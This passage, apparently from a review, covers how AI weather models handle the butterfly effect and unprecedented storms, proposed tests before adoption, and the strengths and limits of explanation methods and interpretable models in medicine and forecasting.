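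Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that an AI model did not reproduce the effect. Small differences in the starting conditions grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size, which would imply that ever better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. With errors as large as those in today's measurements, the growth looked mostly realistic. Eos (2023), reporting on the study, notes that these measurement errors still limit forecasts far more than the butterfly effect does. In their 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig tested several newer models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from rounding noise in the computation.

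*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this flaw makes the models accurate. Because the training data leave out small, fast processes such as individual clouds, a network can learn how these processes usually affect large weather patterns without learning how quickly they magnify errors.

Part of the evidence comes from Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network's errors grow much more like those of a physics-based model, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained on all the variables had about seven times the error of one trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

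Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct past weather from later conditions. These networks worked for up to 6.5 days into the past, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy the information needed to recover earlier states of the atmosphere. Accurate output therefore does not prove that a network follows the laws of physics.

Failing the butterfly test is therefore a good reason to forbid certain uses of a model, but a poor reason to reject it for daily forecasting. For example, a service shouldn't use such a model to estimate how much warning a new satellite would add, because the model would overstate the benefit of smaller errors in the starting state. An ensemble that gets its variety only from very small changes to the starting state would also produce overconfident forecasts.

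### Filling the gap in the training data

ERA5 shows storms as weaker than they were, so DeepMind's cyclone model learns from a database of storm strengths that specialists compiled. Section 1 described how much this helped. The database corrects the strength of past storms, but it can't provide an example stronger than any on record, and Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that the model's forecasts would start to fail on such storms.

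Large ensembles let a model give a small probability to an extreme outcome without forecasting it outright, and the results for 2022 show that this works for heat. But if a network's training data leave it unable to produce an outcome, running it a thousand times instead of fifty may not help. None of the 5,100 forecasts from the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms reached the lowest pressures observed, and the few that approached 970 hPa did so because the computation was breaking down.

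Physics-based models can supply the missing examples by simulating thousands of years of plausible weather, including storms nobody has observed. Developers can then add the simulated storms to the training data. Because strong storms are rare in simulations too, Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast AI model to pick out the simulations that seem likely to produce an extreme, and concentrating the heavy computation on those. In a university release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh and Sun describe this as a feedback loop between the two kinds of model. An AI model trained this way would also learn the simulation's errors about extreme storms, and few observations exist to correct them.

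Other hybrids build physics into the model, either by replacing only some parts of a physics-based model with networks or by penalising a network during training when it breaks a physical law. Zhang and colleagues consider both promising, but Sun and colleagues are more doubtful about the penalty. In a real hurricane, wind and pressure balance each other in a known way, and FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance near the storm's centre. The version trained on data that included strong storms broke it about as badly as the version trained without them, yet predicted their strength far better. Enforcing the balance might therefore have made the forecasts more physically consistent without making the predicted storms any stronger.

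For now, the remedy is to keep running both kinds of model, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. This costs more than switching to AI alone, but it gives forecasters a second forecast from a model whose predictions are not capped at the historical record. If the two models disagree about an extreme, the forecaster at least knows that it needs attention.

### Tests before relying on a new model

A weather service that can run a candidate model could do most of the following in a few weeks.

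1. Ask the developer which years the model trained on, and test it only on later ones. For each kind of dangerous weather, find out whether the training data contain an equally strong example anywhere in the world.
2. Set the thresholds for extreme weather from past data before looking at any forecast. Score every case, including those in which nothing happened, and then report missed events and false alarms separately.
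3. Compare ensembles with ensembles. Include the statistically corrected physics-based ensemble, since forecasters would use that if they rejected the new model.
4. Score all the models against ERA5, against ECMWF's analysis and against the service's own stations. If the ranking changes with the reference, give most weight to the stations.
5. Keep separate scores for heat, cold, wind and rain, and for the track and intensity of cyclones. Look at sudden turns and rapid intensification on their own, even if there are too few for firm statistics.
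6. Run the four disturbance experiments on the candidate and on a physics-based model. Then strengthen the tropical low step by step until it is deeper than any in the training data, and see whether the candidate weakens it.
7. Try storms that almost happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model sent it on a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. Its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The search can exploit a flaw in the model it uses, so the service should first check that a physics-based model also produces the storm.
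8. Ask the developer to retrain a smaller version without the strongest events and to report how it does on them. A developer who won't do this should at least say so in the model's documentation.
9. Approve the model for each use separately. ECMWF's AI model in 2025 would have passed for tracks and failed for intensity.

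## What explanations of a prediction can and cannot show

Most of the tests described so far need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can show that a model fails but not why. There are three ways to look for the reason. An explanation method produces an account of a trained model's prediction. A developer can also build a model simple enough to read, or researchers can try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent.

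### Heat maps over an image

For images, an explanation method usually produces a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the score. The simplest way to make one is to cover the image piece by piece. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.80. The software greys out one small square, runs the network again and records the new score. If the score falls only to 0.78 when a patch of the left lung is covered, but to 0.35 when a patch of the right lung is covered, the map shows a bright spot over the right-lung patch.

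Faster methods need the network's parameters. Grad-CAM, one of the most common, works in three steps:

1. By its last image-processing layer, the network has turned the X-ray into a stack of small, coarse grids. Each grid has high values wherever a particular learned pattern occurs.
2. The software calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average as that grid's weight.
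3. It adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray.

The grids are often only seven to ten cells across, so a Grad-CAM map can't trace the outline of anything small.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the network's prediction, but not which pattern in that part the network responded to. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a map that highlights a kidney. The doctor sees a kidney there, but the network may have responded to some other pattern in the same place.

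### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Predictions from patient records are easier to explain in this respect, because a blood value or a diagnosis has a meaning of its own. Explanation methods for these predictions usually give each input a share of the prediction. Many calculate the shares as Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

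Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of dying in hospital at 30%, when the average is 5%. It uses two inputs, age and blood pressure. To divide the extra 25 percentage points between them, the explanation software calculates what the model would predict from only some of the inputs.

| Known to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 5% |
| Age only | 10% |
| Blood pressure only | 15% |
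| Both | 30% |

If the software reveals age first, age adds 5 points and blood pressure then adds 20. If it reveals blood pressure first, blood pressure adds 10 and age adds 15. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

age: (5 + 15) / 2 = 10 points

blood pressure: (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points

The shares always add up to the full 25 points. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations of known and unknown inputs, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

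A model that expects a blood pressure can't run without one, so to calculate what it would predict "if it knew only some of the inputs", the software fills the gap with values from other patients. How it chooses those values affects the answer. If a model uses only blood test A, but test B always rises and falls with A, then filling in A at random gives A all 25 points and B none. If the software fills in only values of A that fit this patient's B, knowing B is as good as knowing A, and each gets 12.5 points. Random filling credits only the inputs the model uses, while matched filling also credits inputs that carry the same information. A hospital that wants to know whether its model relies on a patient's race or on a neighbourhood that correlates with race could get different answers from the two methods.

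Filling in values at random also creates impossible patients, such as a newborn with a diagnosis of dementia. A developer could hide a biased rule by building a model that detects such patients and does not apply the rule to them. The explanation software would then report that the rule had little influence. Cinà and colleagues accept that SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, is vulnerable to attacks like this, and they repeat the advice to keep unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

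The share of a prediction that an explanation assigns to one input does not show what treatment would achieve. If low blood pressure accounts for 15 points of a patient's predicted risk, raising it would not necessarily lower the real risk by 15 points, or at all.

### A model whose graphs are the whole model

A generalised additive model needs no separate explanation. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

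E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no event such as death is its probability, *p*. The function g turns that probability into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), a scale on which the model can add contributions without predicting a risk below 0% or above 100%. The starting value b₀ is the same for everyone. Each *x* is one input, such as age, and each *f* is a curve that the training program fits to past cases. Because each curve depends on only one input, a doctor can read from the graph for age what the model adds at age 80.

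Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₀ is −2.5, the age curve adds 0.8 at age 80, and a history of asthma subtracts 0.4. The total for an 80-year-old with asthma is −2.1, which converts to a risk of 11%. Without asthma, the total is −1.7 and the risk is 15%. A doctor who saw this would object, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

In the 1990s, the American pneumonia project mentioned in section 3 compared ways of predicting which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers decided against using the network because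 it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to this problem with a generalised additive model that also included some pairs of inputs. On data from 14,199 patients, it reached an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest, which combines too many decision trees for anyone to read. The asthma effect was visible in the model, and an expert could correct it by hand.

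Ordinary testing would have missed this fault because the prediction was accurate. Patients with asthma did die less often under the usual care, and would have at any other hospital that treated them the same way. Using the score to send them home would have caused harm by taking away the treatment that kept their risk low.

Reading a model also has limits. A doctor can recognise a wrong curve only if medicine already knows roughly what the right one looks like. If two inputs are correlated, the model may split an effect between them misleadingly. For example, deleting asthma from the inputs might just move its effect to asthma medication. The approach suits tables of named inputs, since a curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing. Cinà and colleagues recommend a readable model wherever possible, and cite one for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate algorithm.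 Developers working with raw images or global weather maps mostly can't use readable models.

### Reading features inside a trained network

Individual numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for combinations of them, mainly with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network trained on the internal numbers of the first. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied one to Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which has 16 processing layers, each holding 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points around the globe. The autoencoder learned to rebuild the 512 numbers at each point by adding together at most 32 patterns from a dictionary of 4,096. It learned these patterns, called features, without labels for what they should represent, and the researchers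 compared them with known weather afterwards.

One feature was active mainly where there was a tropical cyclone. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single internal number. Two other features followed the seasonal extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. The researchers suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather, but they have shown only a correlation. Some features followed GraphCast's grid rather than anything in the atmosphere.

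The researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained GraphCast with random parameters to separate what GraphCast had learned from patterns already in the weather data. The untrained model's features also had daily and yearly rhythms, because the weather data have them, but they mostly marked fixed regions of the globe and matched weather patterns much less well.

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention. MacMillan and Ouellette turned the cyclone feature up or down inside GraphCast and let the forecast continue. The predicted storm strengthened or weakened accordingly, and a check of force balance suggested that the altered storms were physically consistent. GraphCast therefore uses this feature to forecast storms, which a correlation alone couldn't have shown.

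A repeated search for the same features can give different results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, examined GraphCast's internal numbers for 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They trained five autoencoders on the same layer, changing only the random starting point. Each found features related to cyclones, but not the same ones, and the median F1 score of the best feature ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. A statement such as "feature 613 was active" therefore depends on the autoencoder's random starting point as well as on GraphCast.

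Even the best feature was an unreliable sign of a storm. In Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it matched the storm closely at its peak but was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, which is when a forecaster might most want to know whether the model has detected it. Liu and colleagues also estimated how widely GraphCast spreads information about each property of a cyclone across its features. A storm's position was related to the equivalent of about 19 features, the pattern of pressure around it to about 60 and its intensity to about 700. The figure of 700 may be an overestimate, because their measure for intensity gives weight to any feature that does better than one that is never active. Even so, information about intensity seems to be spread across many features, and intensity is the property that meteorologists find hardest to account for in these models.

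One result hints at how the network produces the forecast. In early layers, the best position feature matched where the cyclone was at that moment. In deeper layers, it better matched where the cyclone would be six hours later. We would expect this if the network moves the storm's position forward as it processes the data.

Researchers have begun similar work on medical images. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, found features in a mammogram model that correspond to masses and suspicious calcifications, often in the regions marked in the reference data. The study also found several confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, report that features from a chest X-ray model were easier to interpret than its raw internal numbers. They used another AI model to name the features, so the names may be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for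 Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes features that correspond to anatomy. Examining such features is a promising way for developers to find shortcuts, but a radiologist who knows that a network has a feature for masses still doesn't know how much a mass contributed to one woman's score.

### Whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did. It can look convincing without being faithful, because doctors judge a heat map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at.

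*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps used to explain an image network's predictions depend on what the network has learned. It replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing learned remained. A faithful map should change completely. Maps from plain gradients, the simplest calculation of how much each pixel affects the output, did change, and so did Grad-CAM's. Maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same. They mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, so they can look good even when the network has learned nothing. A map that passes this test depends on the network but may still describe it incorrectly.

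Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. These results are a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but it is less clear what they imply about whether the maps accurately show what the network used. If a map misses a tumour, the map may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show that the network wrongly relied on something else.

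Researchers can get around this by planting the fault themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a known artificial cue and tested whether explanation methods would reveal it to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some also highlighted a cue that the network wasn't using. So explanations are weakest for cues like the racial information in X-rays, which no radiologist can see.

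Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations can be unfaithful, that different methods can explain the same prediction differently, and that there is no agreed measure of how good an explanation is. They reply that every technology can fail, and that people can still use it if they know how it fails. That is reasonable for a developer who can try several methods and run the tests above, but a doctor on a ward round can't do either.

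### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

A faithful explanation is useful to clinicians only if it changes what they do when the model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part online. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

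The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, to measure their own accuracy. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and the other 231 to see the prediction alone. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, notes that the model was systematically biased in three of the cases. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

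The researchers made the fault easy to spot. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that the heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the map should have seen that the model wasn't basing its prediction on the lungs.

| | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
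|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements without AI. With a biased model they were right in about 62%, and the heat maps raised this only to about 64%. Jabbour said the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on how much clinicians over-relied on the biased models. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have.

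Clinicians on a ward might be more careful than in an online survey, or they might be more rushed. The participants were also younger than average, and each saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to notice that the model rated every very old patient as likely to have pneumonia. Someone looking at a few hundred of its predictions together would probably have noticed the pattern.

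Other experiments also find that most of the benefit comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

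In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further (P = 0.34), but it did increase trust and confidence. That added trust may make clinicians more likely to accept the model's mistakes.

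### Forecasters with an hour to spare

Unlike the clinicians in these experiments, forecasters can compare a model with a stream of other evidence about the same storm and learn the result the same day. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on live weather at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed from 2 May to 3 June 2022. Two groups issued hourly forecasts of tornadoes, large hail and severe wind, one to three hours ahead. Both could use a physics-based ensemble of 18 forecasts. One group also had a learned predictor that turned the ensemble's output into a probability of each hazard for each storm.

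Each group had two forecasters from the US National Weather Service and four to six other participants, such as researchers. The organisers assigned people at random and moved them between groups during the week. Members of the group with the predictor could click on a storm to open an explanation that listed five important inputs and marked how the storm's values compared with those of past storms that had produced the hazard. The five inputs for a hazard were the same for every storm, so the explanation gave context but didn't show which inputs had driven that storm's probability.

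The predictor helped professional forecasters produce better-calibrated probabilities for wind, hail and tornadoes. On a measure that combines detection with false alarms, forecasters who had it scored 20 to 25% higher for wind and hail and over 50% higher for tornadoes, though there were only 70 tornado reports, compared with 815 for wind. On 3 May, for example, the predictor highlighted north-west Ohio, where the ensemble had only a weak signal of wind too light to count as severe. The forecasters who could see this included the area, and severe wind occurred there.

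Most participants rated the explanations at least somewhat useful, and some said they understood the predictor better after seeing its inputs. Others barely opened the explanations or didn't know how to use them to change a forecast, and some complained of information overload. The group that had the predictor and its explanations reported viewing more of the other products than the group without them, although Flora and colleagues had expected it to view fewer. The two groups were about equally confident, even though one group's forecasts were better.

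This experiment can't show whether the explanations made any forecast more accurate, because the same group received both the predictor and the explanations. Testing that would have required a third group with only the predictor. The participants also had only a few days with the tool, and people who apply for such experiments tend to be keen on new technology. Flora and colleagues cite an earlier finding, from outside weather forecasting, that explanations help mainly when the AI is wrong or the case is unusual. Explanations gave Jabbour's clinicians almost no help in that situation, so a weather service shouldn't count on this benefit without testing for it.

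### What makes forecasters trust a model

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters for about 90 minutes each between October 2021 and May 2022. Each forecaster saw one of two unfamiliar prototypes, either a neural network that predicts what type of storm will form or a random forest that predicts large hail. The forecasters rated their prototype's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after a short introduction and again after reading information on six topics, such as its training and past accuracy.

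The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. Information on past accuracy raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, a description of the modelling technique for 13, details of the training for 11, and details of the developers also for 11. All nine who could explore the storm-type model's output on an interactive map trusted it more afterwards, partly because they could check whether the storms developed as they expected.

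The forecasters disagreed about how much they needed to understand a model. One said they would adopt a model that performed well without knowing how it produced its output. Another distrusted any black box before understanding it and seeing it in action. This second forecaster raised the hail model's rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with it before trusting it further. Several wanted to be taught how a model works in training sessions before the storm season, because they would have no time for explanations on the day of a storm.

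These ratings measure trust, and a forecaster can trust a model more without having better reasons to. A developer's good reputation raised trust for most of the 16, but it is poor evidence that a particular hail forecast is right. Accuracy figures are much better evidence and, encouragingly, persuaded the most people. *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary results from interviews with more than 25 forecasters, which suggest one reason developers' explanations can fail to give forecasters what they need. Developers tend to explain how a model works technically, whereas forecasters want to know how it would fit into their decisions and what they could tell an emergency manager.

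### Finding faults across many cases

Explanations work best when someone has time to collect many of them and check what they suggest. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Closer examination showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Staff or relatives often call a priest because they expect the patient to die, so the model would give misleading predictions in a hospital where priests visited everyone or no one.

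A hospital could look for such faults using the scores and outcomes it stored during a silent test. It would calculate how much each input contributed to each patient's score, then sort the patients into correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct all-clears. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the most influential inputs across these four groups and checking whether age, race or length of stay has a suspiciously large influence overall. For the first Epic Sepsis Model, this would probably have drawn attention to antibiotic orders.

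A pattern found in the explanations is only a suspicion, because the explanation method may have produced it. Averaging over many patients removes random errors but not systematic ones, such as a tendency to highlight edges in an image. The hospital therefore needs a second test that doesn't depend on the explanation. It could evaluate only the scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, as Kamran and colleagues did, or cover the marker in the corner of an X-ray and see whether the score changes.

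The hospital can also test how its staff use explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers took ten cases where software had recommended an insulin dose, shuffled the reasons attached to the doses, and gave them to doctors without mentioning the shuffling. If doctors followed the recommendations as readily with shuffled reasons as with real ones, a hospital would know that the reasons weren't helping them judge the dose. The test would have to use past cases, so that no patient could be harmed.

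### Why an explanation cannot certify one prediction

A sensible explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is right if wrong predictions usually come with sensible explanations too. CLIX-M warns that the same inputs can dominate both correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose a network reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 900 right, and its heat map falls on the lungs in 90% of the correct cases and 80% of the incorrect ones. Seeing the heat map on the lungs then raises the probability that a reading is correct only from 90% to about 91%.

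| Heat map | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the lungs | 810 | 80 | 91% |
| Elsewhere | 90 | 20 | 82% |

A reassuring map should raise a doctor's confidence in a prediction only from 90% to 91%, and an odd map should lower it to 82%. A doctor who rejected every prediction with an odd map would therefore discard 90 correct predictions for every 20 wrong ones. These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure its own by having doctors rate the maps before they learn the diagnoses. The map would be more useful if there were a larger gap between how often wrong predictions and correct predictions come with odd maps.

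Cinà and colleagues defend explanations of single predictions where the inputs have clear meanings. A doctor has a specific reason to doubt a patient's low risk score if the explanation shows that the model treated a blood result as harmless when the doctor considers it alarming, or that it used a mistyped weight of 700 kg. A forecaster has a similar reason to doubt a storm probability that depends on moisture the latest weather balloon didn't detect. In each case, the doctor or forecaster has evidence about an input that the model lacked or weighed wrongly. When nothing in the explanation looks wrong, they have to rely on how often the model has been right in similar cases.

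## When a track record is enough without an explanation

Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify using an opaque model. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two positions. On the Validation View, a clinician may use the model's output once the model has met the safety and reliability standards required of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the model produced that output. Almost all of this literature is about medicine. Weather forecasters face the same question but have argued about it less, perhaps because they see so many forecasts succeed or fail.

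### The comparison with aspirin

The best-known argument for the Validation View comes from the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, although nobody is certain why it works. If doctors accept these drugs because of their results, they can accept an opaque model for the same reason. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, disagree with London but quote his warning that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Such a preference can be lethal because a less accurate model misses more disease, and some of the patients it misses die.

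Plausible theories have harmed patients too. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. The surgeons could explain why they operated, but their patients would have been better served by surgeons who relied only on trial results.

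Unlike lithium, most predictors have no randomised trials supporting them. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) notes that most AI devices had reached the American market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. London's comparison therefore supports using a model like the ECG network in Taiwan, which reduced deaths in a trial, but not a model whose only evidence is the vendor's fact sheet.

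Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way from one decade to the next, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a model with frozen parameters can become wrong when the world changes. In their example, a factory pollutes one neighbourhood, and a model correctly learns to treat doubtful scans from that postcode as serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may overrate cancers there, and some patients will have surgery they don't need.

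A drug trial tests one substance, and doctors can read what kinds of patients took part. A neural network's answer varies with each patient's inputs. If a patient has an unusual combination of inputs, the answer may depend on a pattern that hardly anyone in the network's trial shared, and the doctor cannot tell this from the average result.

### Reliable for which patients?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the Validation View a theory, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose a program calculates doses of chemotherapy. The doctor doesn't need to follow the calculation but does need evidence that the program is reliable, which can come from four places:

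- Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They vary the model to find out whether a result depends on some arbitrary simplification.
- The program, and the methods used to build it, have a history of successes and failures.
- Experts in the field judge the program and its results.

They also argue that explanation software can't replace this evidence. If a program explains a black box with a heat map, the user needs a reason to believe the heat map, and can't get one by inspecting the program if it is also too complex to follow.

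This is a good objection to explanation software, and the heat maps that barely changed when researchers randomised the network show that the problem occurs in practice. The objection doesn't apply to a model whose graphs are the whole model, because there is no second program to trust. It also doesn't rule out explanation software permanently. Researchers could plant known faults in many networks and count how often a method finds them. If a method did well, its record would be a reason to trust it, as Durán and Jongsma recommend.

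Durán and Jongsma's article isn't entirely clear about transparency. Véliz and colleagues point out that it first says reliability doesn't require transparency and later says transparency is necessary to establish reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency among their critics' most common concerns.

The harder problem is choosing which group of cases to judge reliability by. At Tufts, the sepsis model caught nearly twice the share of cases in patients over 69 as in those under 34. A doctor treating a 30-year-old should use the figure for the younger group. But the patient may also be pregnant or have had a transplant, and each detail that makes the comparison group more like the patient also makes it smaller. Philosophers call this the generality problem. There is no rule for where to stop, so anyone who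 relies on a track record has to weigh how closely the group resembles the patient against how many cases it contains.

Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies from place to place. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

A model's reliability can give doctors a reason to believe its prediction, but it doesn't settle what they should do about it. For example, a reliable model may warn that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, and others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction.

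### Explanations added afterwards

Babic and colleagues object to rules that would make explanations a condition for selling medical AI. The usual explanation software fits a simpler model to the black box's predictions. The two models must differ in some cases, because a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary, and a doctor can't tell whether a particular patient is one of those cases. They call the result "ersatz understanding". They add that two almost identical images can receive very different explanations, and that an approximate explanation could mislead someone investigating the cause of a failure.

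One proposal is for regulators to require well-designed clinical trials for higher-risk devices and to let users change a model's inputs to see how the output responds. Its proponents compare such a model to an approved drug. Many doctors have never read the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that a regulator has approved it and that other experts have examined it.

Holm replies that an account can be inexact and still explain. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it explains why the pressure in a tyre rises as the tyre warms. But engineers know roughly at what pressures and temperatures the gas law breaks down, and nobody can yet give similar limits for a heat map of one patient's X-ray. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach this standard, so for now Babic and colleagues have the better case about single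 predictions.

They make an exception for rationing. If a model's estimate of kidney damage decides who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would prefer a readable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate. A patient who is refused a machine can reasonably ask what the rule was and whether it was fair, and a record of accurate predictions doesn't answer either question. The exception also covers the American risk score used to ration extra care among patients, even though that score had a good record of predicting costs.

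### Whether readable models must be less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects both opaque models and explanations added to them, and wants developers to build models that people can read from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a book-length survey of the field, presents her rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. According to the survey, the rule would probably leave few or no black boxes in such decisions.

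London's warning about lethal prejudice assumes that readable models are less accurate, which Rudin denies. A developer who can read a model notices errors in the data and corrects them in the next version, so readability may make the model more accurate over time. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin thinks this holds especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as patient records. The readable pneumonia model supports her view, since it predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest.

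The evidence is thinner for images. Rudin and Radin cite networks that developers made more interpretable without losing much accuracy. One such design classifies a picture by its resemblance to stored examples. A radiologist could compare the new scan with the stored example but still wouldn't know which property made the network treat them as alike.

Taken literally, Rudin's rule requires a proof that nobody can give, because someone might always find a better readable model. A more practical rule would require the developer to build the best readable model it can, test both models on the same cases and publish the difference. Kamran and colleagues did something close to this when they compared Epic's sepsis model with a simple one based on vital signs and past visits, and the simple one did about as well. For hurricanes, the closest equivalent to a readable model is a physics-based one.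 DeepMind's model gained about a day of lead time over ECMWF's on Atlantic tracks, so the practical rule would allow its use for those forecasts.

Models that people can read also need a track record. Epic's first sepsis model was a weighted sum that hospital administrators could read, yet it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine.

### What clinicians do with the output

Hatherley and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that opaque models may be more accurate, but reply that accuracy helps a patient only if someone acts on the output. Suppose an opaque model finds 90 of 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85. If doctors follow up 80% of the opaque model's correct alarms and 95% of the readable model's, they follow up 72 cancers with the opaque model and about 81 with the readable one.

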